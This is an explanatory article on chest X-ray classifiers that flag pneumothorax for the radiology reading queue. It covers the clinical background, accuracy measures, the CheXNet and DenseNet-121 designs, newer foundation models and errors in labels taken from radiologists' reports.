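# Chest X-ray classifiers and their use in flagging urgent findings such as pneumothorax

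## Pneumothorax, chest X-rays and the reading queue

A chest X-ray classifier is software that scores a chest X-ray for each finding on a fixed list. A finding is an abnormality or device visible on the image, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion) or a pacemaker. The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from large numbers of labelled images. Most classifiers are multi-label, meaning they score each finding separately, so one image can have several findings or none. Some hospitals use the scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, should read first. If the score for an urgent finding exceeds a chosen threshold, the software flags the image, which then moves towards the front of the reading queue.

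Much of this work concerns pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Few chest X-rays show one, and those that do are easy to misread.

### Air around the lung

A pneumothorax is air in the space between the pleurae, two thin membranes that cover the lung and line the inside of the chest wall. This space normally holds a few millilitres of fluid and no air. Air can get in when a blister on the lung surface bursts, a broken rib or a knife pierces the chest, a needle is misplaced during a medical procedure, or a ventilator overstretches the lung. The lung then shrinks away from the chest wall. *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* (Jain, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly incidence of cases without injury at 4.2 to 16.8 per 100,000 men and 3.8 to 9.8 per 100,000 women. The typical symptoms are sudden chest pain, breathlessness and a dry cough.

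Many of these patients are in no immediate danger. *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit* (Sakai, Hiyama and colleagues, 2020) follows a 2010 British guideline under which a pneumothorax is large if the gap between lung and chest wall exceeds 2 cm at the level where the main airway enters the lung. Doctors usually remove the air from a large pneumothorax, but they usually just observe a patient who has a small one and is not very breathless. A flag for "pneumothorax" therefore covers patients with different needs.

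Tension pneumothorax is an emergency in which the leak acts as a one-way valve, so air enters the pleural space and cannot get out. Pressure builds, the lung on that side collapses, and the heart and great vessels shift towards the other side. Death results mainly from the effect on the circulation. Blood flows back to the heart because the pressure in the veins is slightly higher than in the heart's right upper chamber. *Heart in Distress*, a 2026 review of shock, describes how rising pressure in the chest shrinks that difference. The right side of the heart fills less, so it sends less blood through the lungs to the left side, and output drops even though the heart muscle may be sound. The body compensates for a while, but according to *Tension pneumothorax, is it a really life-threatening condition?* a patient can deteriorate suddenly after a critical point. A European guideline, *Cardiac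 arrest in the perioperative period*, warns that mechanical ventilation can convert a simple pneumothorax into a tension pneumothorax.

Doctors should treat a suspected tension pneumothorax without waiting for a radiologist's report. The German guideline presented in *Prehospital management of chest injuries in severely injured patients* (Waydhas, Prediger and colleagues, 2024) calls for immediate decompression when breath sounds are absent on one side and the patient has severe respiratory or circulatory trouble. *Uncomplicated circulatory shock*, a review of emergency treatment, also advises inserting a needle without waiting for an X-ray. A faster report is therefore more likely to help patients whose pneumothorax nobody has yet suspected, including those in whom it is still small and may grow.

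### How it looks on an X-ray

In a patient who is standing or sitting, the air rises to the top and outer side of the chest. The edge of the lung appears as a fine line, and the dark area beyond it has none of the branching vessels that normally reach the chest wall. Sakai and colleagues cite a series in which 62 of 73 pneumothoraces on upright X-rays appeared in this region.

Very sick or injured patients often have their X-ray taken lying on their back (supine), which changes where the air collects. Among 68 pneumothoraces in supine intensive-care patients, cited by Sakai and colleagues, 44% lay at the front of the chest near the heart, 29% beneath the lung and only 13% in the usual place at the top and side. The lung edge may not show as a line, so the radiologist has to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusually crisp heart border or the "deep sulcus" sign, an abnormally deep, dark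 groove where the diaphragm meets the ribs. In elderly patients, skin folds are a common cause of lines that look like a lung edge. Jain and colleagues also list catheters, heart-monitor leads and large air pockets within a diseased lung as causes.

Small pneumothoraces are hard even for specialists to detect. Dal and Kaya (2025), in *Multidisciplinary Evaluation of an AI-Based Pneumothorax Detection Model*, showed 152 chest X-rays to 15 doctors who had no other information about the patients. Computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sectional images of the chest, had confirmed a pneumothorax in half of the cases. Radiologists recognised 81% of the 37 small ones, emergency physicians 77% and general practitioners 55%. Only three radiologists took part, and a doctor who knows the patient's history may do better. On the other hand, these readers had to answer only one question about each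 image, unlike doctors on an ordinary shift.

Larger comparisons with CT give a lower figure. *Chest ultrasound vs. Radiograph for pneumothorax diagnosis performed by emergency healthcare workers* (Bouillon-Minois, Burlet and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies of 3,171 emergency patients, 702 of whom had a pneumothorax. Chest X-ray detected 48.1% of cases (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.4) and was correctly negative in 99.8% of patients without a pneumothorax. Two reviews of trauma patients also found low detection rates. Cochrane's *How accurate is chest ultrasonography compared to supine chest radiography* (2020) put detection on supine X-rays at 47%, and *Comparing the Diagnostic Performance of Lung Ultrasonography and Chest Radiography* (Sheng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) put it at 37%.

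A reported pneumothorax is thus nearly always real, but a clear X-ray is only weak evidence that an injured patient doesn't have one. Detection varied widely around these averages, from 9% to 76% in the individual studies that Bouillon-Minois and colleagues pooled, and the reviewers rated the overall quality as low. All but 59 of their patients had injuries. Readers would probably find a larger share of pneumothoraces on upright X-rays of walking patients, where the air collects in a more visible place. The reference standard, meaning whatever a study counts as the truth, matters for software too. If researchers test a classifier against radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, pneumothoraces visible only on CT do not count as misses.

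### From the X-ray machine to the report

A clinician requests the X-ray and states the reason and the urgency. A radiographer takes the image and sends it to the hospital's digital archive, where it joins the reading queue, also called the worklist. The treating team can usually open the image straight away. In an emergency department or an intensive care unit, a doctor often looks at the image and acts on it long before a radiologist reads it. If a general practitioner (GP) referred the patient, who has since gone home, the image may well wait its turn in the queue before anyone qualified to interpret it sees it.

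A queue forms whenever images arrive faster than radiologists can read them, even if only for part of the day. Hospitals take X-rays at night and at weekends, when fewer radiologists are working, and those radiologists also have CT and MRI scans to report. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, note that staffing and demand for imaging do not match in several regions.

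The simplest way to work through the queue is first in, first out, with the radiologist always opening the oldest image. An image of a collapsed lung then waits as long as a normal one that arrived at the same time. Hospitals commonly let urgent requests go ahead of routine ones and use arrival order within each group. This helps when the requesting doctor already suspects something serious. But the doctor chooses the priority before the image is taken, and Irmici, Cè and colleagues (2023) point out in *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* that it does not always match what the image shows. An unexpected pneumothorax on a routine request therefore waits among the routine images. A classifier can correct the order because it works from the image itself.

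Reporting times vary greatly between countries and hospitals, but England publishes national figures. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) gives provisional data for March 2026, when the NHS carried out 647,910 chest X-rays, or about 21,000 a day. The median time from test to report was 2 days, and 28% of reports came out on the day of the test, compared with 60% for all CT scans and 94% for ultrasound. GPs requested 172,375 of the chest X-rays. The median for these was also 2 days, but 33% were reported the same day. This implies a same-day share of about 26% for the rest, which include emergency and inpatient X-rays. Their share may be lower because hospital doctors have often already looked at their own patients' images, so the formal report is less urgent.

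NHS England counts reporting times in calendar days, so a report after twenty minutes and one after ten hours look the same. The data also do not separate urgent from routine requests or record when the treating doctor first opened the image. They still show that, in a large public health system in 2026, a typical chest X-ray waits long enough for its place in the queue to matter.

### Three uses of the same score

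The consequences of a classifier's error depend on how the hospital uses its score. If the score is used only to reorder the reading queue, the radiologist still reads every image. An image with a pneumothorax that the software missed stays in the queue, but it may wait somewhat longer than before because flagged images move ahead of it.

Software can also mark findings while the radiologist has the image open, for example by outlining a suspected pneumothorax. This can change the report, for better or worse, but it does not shorten the wait for an image that nobody has opened yet. In the most ambitious use, the software issues the report without a radiologist reading the image, so nobody in the radiology department has a chance to catch a pneumothorax that the software missed.

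One product may offer more than one of these functions, and studies of one use are easy to mistake for evidence about another. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues describe worklist prioritisation, image interpretation and report generation as separate stages of the radiology workflow. For urgent findings, the relevant use is reordering the queue, and the outcome of interest is time.

### Measuring accuracy

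Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which truly show a pneumothorax. The invented numbers below are enough to define the usual measures.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of images that truly show the finding, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the software flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. When a radiologist opens a flagged image, the probability that the flag is right is the positive predictive value, or precision, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags are false alarms, even though the software is right about 95% of the images without a pneumothorax, because those images far outnumber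 the ones with a pneumothorax.

In practice, the prevalence of pneumothorax varies widely with the patients being X-rayed. It averaged 27.6% in the trauma studies of Bouillon-Minois and colleagues, whereas Dal and Kaya found 76 CT-confirmed cases among 51,326 X-rays from one emergency department, or roughly 0.15%. The second figure is a minimum, since many patients with a pneumothorax never have a CT scan. At the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of a classifier's alerts are false when prevalence is lower.

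All the counts in the table depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. Two other measures summarise how well the scores rank the images across all possible thresholds. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The example contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. In 16 × 931 = 14,896 of them, or 76%, the true case is above the threshold and the other image is below it, so the order is certainly right. In 4 × 49 = 196 pairs, or 1%, it is certainly wrong. The order of the rest depends on the exact scores, so the sensitivity and specificity at this one threshold only narrow the AUROC to between 0.76 and 0.99. Nor can a hospital tell from a high AUROC how many false alarms it will get at the threshold it picks.

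When images are ranked from highest score to lowest, the precision at each true case is the share of images up to and including that point that are true cases. If the first two pneumothoraces rank 1st and 4th, the precision is 100% at the first and 50% at the second. Average precision is the mean of these values over all 20 cases. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 at any prevalence, but an average precision of only about 0.02 here, close to the prevalence. For a rare finding, average precision is therefore more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms near the top of the list, which are the ones that take up a radiologist's time.

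### What a flag must do to help a patient

A classifier that ranks X-rays well helps a patient with a pneumothorax only if several other conditions are met. The X-ray has to show the pneumothorax in some form, and the software has to score the image above the threshold. The flag has to arrive while the image is still waiting to be read, and the radiologist has to open the image sooner because of it and recognise the pneumothorax. Someone then has to tell the treating clinician, and the clinician must not already know. Finally, the clinician has to act sooner as a result, and this has to help the patient, which it may not if the pneumothorax is small and needs only observation.

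The later steps can fail even when the report is prompt. *Management of a Pneumothorax Found Intraoperatively During Emergent Surgery* (Goddard, Hueniken and colleagues, 2025) describes an 87-year-old man on a ventilator who needed an urgent airway operation after a cardiac arrest and chest compressions. An X-ray during the operation showed a moderate pneumothorax. The surgical team was told while still operating, but the surgeon decided to wait until afterwards to put in a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Radiology first read a second X-ray as unchanged, then corrected this after the operation to an expanding pneumothorax under tension. An intensive-care doctor put in the drain and the man recovered. Moving the first X-ray up a reading queue would not have helped him, because the surgeon already knew the result and chose to wait. Goddard and colleagues think the team should have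 released the air as soon as that X-ray showed it.

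## How the network turns one image into many findings

The network computes the score behind a flag by applying a fixed sequence of arithmetic to the image's pixels. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network design from 2016, is a good example. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, still called it the state of the art for chest X-rays, and many later designs keep the same broad steps.

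### From image file to feature maps

X-ray machines usually save images as DICOM files, the standard medical format. In some of these files the brightness scale runs backwards, so the software has to invert it first. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical preparation, which included correcting inverted images, rescaling the brightness to 256 grey levels, increasing the contrast and resizing every image to a square. Resizing discards most of the pixels. X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, average about 2,500 × 3,500 pixels, or almost nine million, while a network input of 224 × 224 has about 50,000.

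The network then applies convolutions, each of which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds the products. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 side by side gives −40 + 80 − 40 = 0 over an even patch of lung with brightness 40, 40, 40, and −40 + 180 − 40 = 100 over a thin bright line with brightness 40, 90, 40. The grid of results, called a feature map, has high values wherever the image contains a thin, bright vertical line. Most real filters are 3 × 3, and their weights come from training. Between convolutions the network sets negative values to zero, because a stack of convolutions with nothing in between would be equivalent to a single one.

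Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they can respond to combinations of features, such as a thin line with no vessels beyond it. At several points the network shrinks the maps, so each remaining value summarises a larger part of the chest.

In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. DenseNet groups its layers into four blocks, and within a block each layer receives the feature maps of all the earlier layers and adds 32 of its own. Later layers can therefore still use fine detail from early ones. The connections also help training because corrections pass through fewer layers to reach the early ones. From a 224 × 224 image, DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 feature maps of 7 × 7 values each. A pooling step averages each map into one number, and the final layer receives only these 1,024 averages.

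### One sigmoid per finding

For each finding, the final layer multiplies the 1,024 averages by a separate set of weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. The total, z, can be any positive or negative number. A sigmoid function converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The table gives the scores for an invented X-ray with a pneumothorax and a pleural effusion but no enlarged heart. It also gives the results of softmax, another common output function, which divides each finding's e^z by the sum of e^z over all findings.

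| Finding | z | Sigmoid score | Softmax score | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.13 |

Softmax scores always add up to 1, so softmax suits only problems with exactly one right answer. *Automated diagnosis of pneumothorax using an ensemble of convolutional neural networks* (2018) describes such a problem, in which a network had to choose between "normal" and "pneumothorax". When an X-ray can show several findings, a higher softmax score for one lowers the scores for the others. If the effusion in the example were larger and its z rose from 0.4 to 3.0, the softmax score for pneumothorax would drop from 0.73 to 0.18, even though the pneumothorax had not changed. At a threshold of 0.5, the network would no longer flag it, whereas the sigmoid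 score would stay at 0.82. Softmax also cannot give every finding a low score, as a normal X-ray requires, unless the list includes a "no finding" answer.

During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy, summed over the findings c:

L = −Σ [ y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ]

Here y_c is 1 if the image has the label and 0 if not, and log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each finding. For the pneumothorax the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20, and for the enlarged heart it is −log(1 − 0.12) = 0.13. The total for the image is 0.84. Confident mistakes add far more to the loss. A score of 0.05 for a pneumothorax that is present would add 3.0.

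The slope of the loss with respect to each z is p − y, which is −0.18, −0.40 and +0.12 in the example. Training therefore raises the first two scores, the effusion's most strongly, and lowers the third. Backpropagation works out how each weight contributed, and an optimiser then changes all the weights slightly. This version of the loss is unweighted, so a rare finding contributes few positive examples to it. The formula also does not allow for wrong labels, which affect the weights just as strongly as correct ones.

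### CheXNet and its reproduction

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) made this design well known with *CheXNet*. They took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and replaced its final layer. They trained the whole network on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. One version gave a single score for pneumonia, while the other gave 14 sigmoid scores and was trained with the unweighted loss.

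The paper's subtitle refers to "radiologist-level pneumonia detection", and the comparison with radiologists covered only pneumonia. Four radiologists at Stanford, with 4 to 28 years of experience, labelled 420 X-rays. The comparison used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A classifier with 25% precision and 80% recall, as in the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, has an F1 of 0.38. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, with a reported difference of 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.084). The best radiologist scored 0.442, slightly higher than CheXNet.

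The study had no independent reference standard such as CT. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, and CheXNet against all four radiologists, then averaged the results. The F1 scores therefore measure agreement among readers who often disagreed. The radiologists also had no side view or patient history, which they would normally use. The comparison is modest evidence about pneumonia and doesn't cover pneumothorax, for which the paper gives only an AUROC of 0.889 against the report-derived labels, compared with 0.841 for the best earlier network.

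In a later external test, reported in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, a CheXNet classifier detected pneumothorax less accurately than both the consensus of radiology residents and that of residents from other specialties. It did poorly on patients who had no chest drain.

Strick, Garcia and Huang (2025), in *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet*, retrained the 14-finding version on the same public dataset. Their faithful copy reached a mean AUROC of 0.79, whereas the original figures average 0.84. For pneumothorax it reached 0.827, against the original 0.889. They then changed the loss function, the optimiser and the random alterations of the training images, and set a separate threshold for each finding. The modified network reached a mean AUROC of 0.85 and a mean F1 of 0.39, which are the paper's headline results. Its AUROC for pneumothorax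 was 0.875, still below the original.

The copy's mean F1 was only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the improved network, but much of that gap probably comes from the thresholds. Strick and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every finding in the copy, which they consider likely too high, and its F1 was zero for several findings. The copy's AUROC of 0.79 shows that its scores did carry information about the findings, but few scores exceeded 0.5. Even the improved network, with an AUROC of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.39, ranked images far better than it separated present from absent findings.

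### A thin line in a small image

Resizing blurs the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Suppose the line is one pixel wide in an image 2,500 pixels across, with brightness 90 against a background of 40. When the image is reduced to 224 pixels across, each new pixel averages about 11 old ones across its width, so the line's brightness falls to about 44. The response of the −1, 2, −1 filter drops from 100 to 9, compared with about 20 at 512 pixels and 41 at 1,024. A weak response is hard to distinguish from random variations in brightness. Resizing affects broader signs, such as a large dark area without vessels, much less.

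Wollek and colleagues measured the effect by training DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 at five input sizes. The AUROCs for three findings were:

| Input size (pixels) | Pneumothorax | Lung nodule | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.799 | 0.669 | 0.858 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.839 | 0.719 | 0.900 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.858 | 0.761 | 0.906 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.859 | 0.780 | 0.909 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.908 |

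Raising the image resolution above 256 pixels barely improved detection of an enlarged heart, but detection of pneumothorax and nodules kept improving. For pneumothorax, the share of image pairs that the network ranked wrongly fell from 14.2% at 256 pixels to 12.3% at 1,024. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the smaller improvements may be due to chance.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer networks. Across five datasets, the best AUROC for pneumothorax rose from 0.892 at 224 pixels to 0.915 at 512, but for an enlarged heart it did not change. They disagree with Wollek and colleagues about using more than 512 pixels. Going from 512 to 1,024 pixels significantly improved the mean AUROC over all findings in only two of 15 comparisons. A mean can hide a gain for one finding, so it is still unclear whether 1,024 pixels helps with pneumothorax.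 The evidence for using at least 512 is stronger because the gain at that size came from several datasets.

### What heat maps can show

Many classifiers display a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions behind a score. CheXNet used class activation maps, which come directly from the final layer. If f_k is the kth feature map and w_(c,k) its weight for finding c, the heat map is

M_c = Σ w_(c,k) f_k

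Averaging M_c over its positions and adding the constant gives z, the number that goes into the sigmoid. So the map breaks the score down by position, at least within the last set of feature maps. With a 224 × 224 input, the map has only 7 × 7 cells, each one seventh of the image's width and height. The software enlarges this grid and smooths it into coloured patches. The grid is far too coarse to trace a pleural line, and each cell depends on parts of the image well outside its borders.

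A heat map can expose a gross error, such as a high pneumothorax score that comes from the wrong side of the chest, but it can't show which feature in the highlighted region raised the score. One of Rajpurkar and colleagues' examples is a patient with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain. In the caption, they attribute the correct prediction to the abnormal lung, but the drain usually lies in the same space as the air, so either could explain a patch of colour there.

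Wollek and colleagues compared heat maps with boxes that people had drawn around the findings. They used Grad-CAM, a related method that works with more kinds of network, and drew boxes around its hottest regions. Two boxes matched if they overlapped by at least 10% of their combined area. This is a low threshold, but the maps matched in only 10 of 18 images with a pneumothorax at the best input size, 1,024 pixels, and in 7 at 512 pixels.

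Wollek and colleagues suspect that networks with small inputs rely on misleading cues. That is plausible for nodules, which no map located at 256 pixels or below. But a map that misses the marked box is weak evidence on its own, and eighteen images is a very small sample. For an enlarged heart, matches fell from 96% at 256 pixels to 54% at 1,024 while the AUROC hardly changed, because the maps at the larger size covered only part of the heart.

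### What has replaced DenseNet-121

Newer classifiers differ from CheXNet in the network they use and in what that network learned before it was trained on labelled findings. ConvNeXt, introduced in 2022, is still a convolutional network but uses some design choices from transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. It can relate distant regions, such as the two lungs, in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network does this gradually over many layers. The amount of computation grows quickly with image size because attention works on pairs of patches. With 16 × 16 patches, a 512 × 512 image has 1,024 patches and about one million pairs, while a 1,024 × 1,024 image has 4,096 patches and almost 17 million pairs.

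Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared the two designs, ConvNeXt and the transformer, using networks of similar size and 816,183 X-rays from seven datasets. Their strongest starting point was DINOv3, a set of weights that Meta had trained on unlabelled, mostly everyday images. At 512 pixels, ConvNeXt equalled or beat the transformer in all six adult datasets, by at most 0.01 in mean AUROC. In the one set of children's X-rays, no network was clearly better. Doubling the width and height to 1,024 pixels made each pass through the training data take 3.6 times as long for ConvNeXt and 7.9 times as long for the transformer. The team also tested a much larger DINOv3 transformer, with seven billion weights, which they left unchanged apart from a new output layer. Its mean AUROC was 0.03 to 0.05 lower than that of the best fully retrained network.

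Strick and colleagues also found no automatic advantage for transformers in detecting pneumothorax. Their transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, reached an AUROC of 0.821, about the same as the CheXNet copy and below the modified DenseNet's 0.875. The training recipe mattered more than whether the model used convolution or attention.

Large collections of chest X-rays may matter even more. Ark+, described in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, continues work that began with *Foundation Ark* (2023). Public datasets use different lists of findings and define some of them differently, which makes the datasets hard to merge. Ark gives each dataset its own output layer on top of a shared network, so nobody has to reconcile the labels. In *Ark+* (2026), Ma, Pang and colleagues trained one such model on 704,363 X-rays and found that it outperformed Google's CXR Foundation Model, which was trained on 821,544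 mostly private images. One model Ma and colleagues released uses Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, but the method also works with other architectures. The released model's training data include ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so good results on those datasets don't show how well it would perform at an unfamiliar hospital.

Other groups start training without finding labels. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) presents CheXFound, which learned from images alone before its developers adapted it to 40 findings. Image-text models learn from X-rays paired with their reports. In contrastive training, the network learns to give an image and its matching report similar numerical descriptions. In autoregressive training, a language model learns to produce the report word by word from the image. Developers can then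 discard the language model and attach a classifier to the image network.

In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with the same image network and the same type of output layer. On MIMIC-CXR, the mean AUROC over 110 findings was 0.878 after contrastive training and 0.897 after autoregressive training. One of their two autoregressive models also had the highest mean AUROC on each of the other two public datasets, ahead of Ark and CheXFound. But on the group's own hospital data, the contrastive version had the higher mean average precision. The autoregressive models were also trained on extra material, including boxes that experts had drawn around pneumothoraces and other findings, so the training method may not account for all of their advantage. The group works for Qure.ai, which sells X-ray software.

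These averages do not show which design detects pneumothorax best. ConvNeXt remains a strong choice for a hospital or company that starts from general-purpose weights and needs to process large images with moderate computing power. It narrowly beat a transformer of the same size, but it might not beat one trained on a million or more X-rays and reports.

General-purpose AI models that accept images need no training on a list of findings, because a user can ask whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, published in December 2025, tested two of them on 2,000 X-rays, half with a pneumothorax. One found 57% of the cases with a precision of 66%, and the other found 88% with a precision of 55%. Those figures imply that the more sensitive model raised a false alarm on about 72% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax. It would have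 moved most of the X-rays to the front if it had been used to reorder a reading queue. These results may not apply to the several generations of general models that have appeared since.

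## Where the labels come from and how often they are wrong

Most of the networks described so far, apart from the general-purpose AI models, learned from report-derived labels, which software extracts from radiologists' written reports. Hospitals already have the reports, so researchers can label hundreds of thousands of X-rays without asking doctors to look at them again. But radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, so they often leave out findings that are unimportant or already known. The software can also misread what they do write.

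### Four public datasets

Much of the research uses four public datasets. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) began with labels for eight findings on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and was later expanded into ChestX-ray14. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California. The images in MIMIC-CXR come from emergency patients in Boston, and the labels come from *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). *PadChest* (Bustos, Pertusa and colleagues, 2019) contains X-rays and Spanish-language reports from a hospital in Alicante.

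| Dataset | Images | Labels | Who or what labelled the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 14 | Software with hand-written rules |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 14 | Software with hand-written rules |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 14 | The CheXpert software and a similar tool, NegBio |
| PadChest | 160,868 | 174 findings, 19 diagnoses | Physicians for about a quarter, a neural network for the rest |

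In ChestX-ray14, 5,298 images (4.7%) have a pneumothorax label, as do 17,313 studies (9.2%) in CheXpert's training set and 9,317 studies (4.1%) in MIMIC-CXR. A study includes all the images from one examination. The 2020 literature review *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* gives the MIMIC-CXR figure as a number of images, which makes pneumothorax look rarer there than it is. Bustos and colleagues class pneumothorax as a finding because a radiologist can recognise it from the image alone, and pneumonia as a diagnosis because it also depends on symptoms and laboratory tests.

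### From sentences to zeros and ones

Suppose a radiologist writes: "Right chest drain in place. Small right pneumothorax unchanged. No definite pneumothorax on the left. Cannot exclude a small left pleural effusion. No pneumonia."

The CheXpert software first searches the report's "impression" section, a short summary, for phrases that radiologists have listed for each finding, including abbreviations such as "ptx". It then classifies each mention by checking for uncertainty, then for negation, then for uncertainty again. It checks for uncertainty first because a negation rule for "exclude" would otherwise make a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" negative. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

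Finally, the software combines the mentions of each finding. One positive mention is enough for a positive label. If there is none, an uncertain mention takes precedence over a negative one. A finding with no mention at all stays blank. Applied to the invented report, these steps give:

| Finding | Mentions | Software's output | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | One positive, one negative | Positive | 1 |
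| Chest drain or other device | One positive | Positive | 1 |
| Pleural effusion | One uncertain | Uncertain | Depends on the policy |
| Pneumonia | One negative | Negative | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | None | Blank | Usually 0 |

The pneumothorax label is right, but it does not record which side the pneumothorax is on. If the right lung had been normal, "no definite pneumothorax" would have been labeled 0, the same as a confident "no pneumothorax", even though "definite" suggests some doubt.

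Small changes in wording can also make the rules mislabel a report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The software labelled the report positive for pneumonia, probably because the "no" grammatically modifies "consolidation".

"Pneumothorax unchanged" at least names the finding. If the radiologist had written only "no change since yesterday", the software would have found no mention of pneumothorax and set the label to 0, even though the pneumothorax was still there. PadChest has an "Unchanged" label for such sentences. Bustos and colleagues advise replacing it with the labels from the patient's previous report, or removing it if there is no such report.

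Treating an unmentioned finding as absent affects most of the data. In about three-quarters of MIMIC-CXR studies, the text that the software searched has no mention of pneumothorax. The assumption is usually reasonable for a new pneumothorax, since a radiologist who sees one will nearly always report it, but it is riskier for a known pneumothorax or a mildly enlarged heart. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* that an image labelled zero for all 30 of their findings can still show an abnormality that is not on the list.

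Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, left blank and uncertain CheXpert labels out of the loss. This avoids wrongly treating a finding as absent because the report doesn't mention it, but in MIMIC-CXR it would raise the share of positive pneumothorax labels from 4% to 18%. A network trained this way would probably give ordinary patients scores that are too high.

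### Five policies for uncertain labels

Irvin and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 with five ways of handling uncertain labels. They tested the resulting models on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. The table shows the AUROCs for atelectasis (a part of the lung that has lost its air), an enlarged heart and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

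| Policy | Treatment of an uncertain label | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ignore | Left out of the loss | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| U-Zeros | Counted as 0 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| U-Ones | Counted as 1 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| U-SelfTrained | Replaced by the score of a U-Ignore network | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| U-MultiClass | Learned as a separate class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

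The gap between the best and worst policies was statistically significant only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart. For pleural effusion and fluid in the lungs, the other two findings tested, the policies differed by less than 0.015. The best policy depends on what radiologists mean when they hedge. When they wrote "atelectasis versus consolidation", the panel often decided that the image showed atelectasis but not consolidation, so counting both as present helped with atelectasis and seemed to hurt with consolidation.

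Irvin and colleagues did not compare the policies for handling uncertain labels on pneumothorax. CheXpert has 2,663 uncertain pneumothorax labels, so counting them as positive would increase the number of positives by about 15%. The effect on overall AUROC may be small, but these cases probably include many of the faint pneumothoraces that are most important to train software on.

The software also has to recognise uncertain wording. For uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, its F1 score was 0.76 on Stanford reports but only 0.17 on the Boston reports that Johnson and colleagues checked. The Boston score is a rough estimate because the sample had just eight such mentions, of which the software found one. Still, rules that developers write for one hospital's phrasing may not suit another's.

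### How often the labels are wrong

Developers usually check their labeling software against people who read the same reports, and by this measure the labels look accurate. On 900 NIH reports, Wang and colleagues found a precision of 94% and a recall of 99% for pneumothorax. The PadChest network reached an F1 of 0.94 when Bustos and colleagues pooled all labels, but 0.49 when they gave each label equal weight, which suggests that it often mislabeled rare findings. The lower figure is imprecise because the test set of 500 sentences had few or no examples of many labels.

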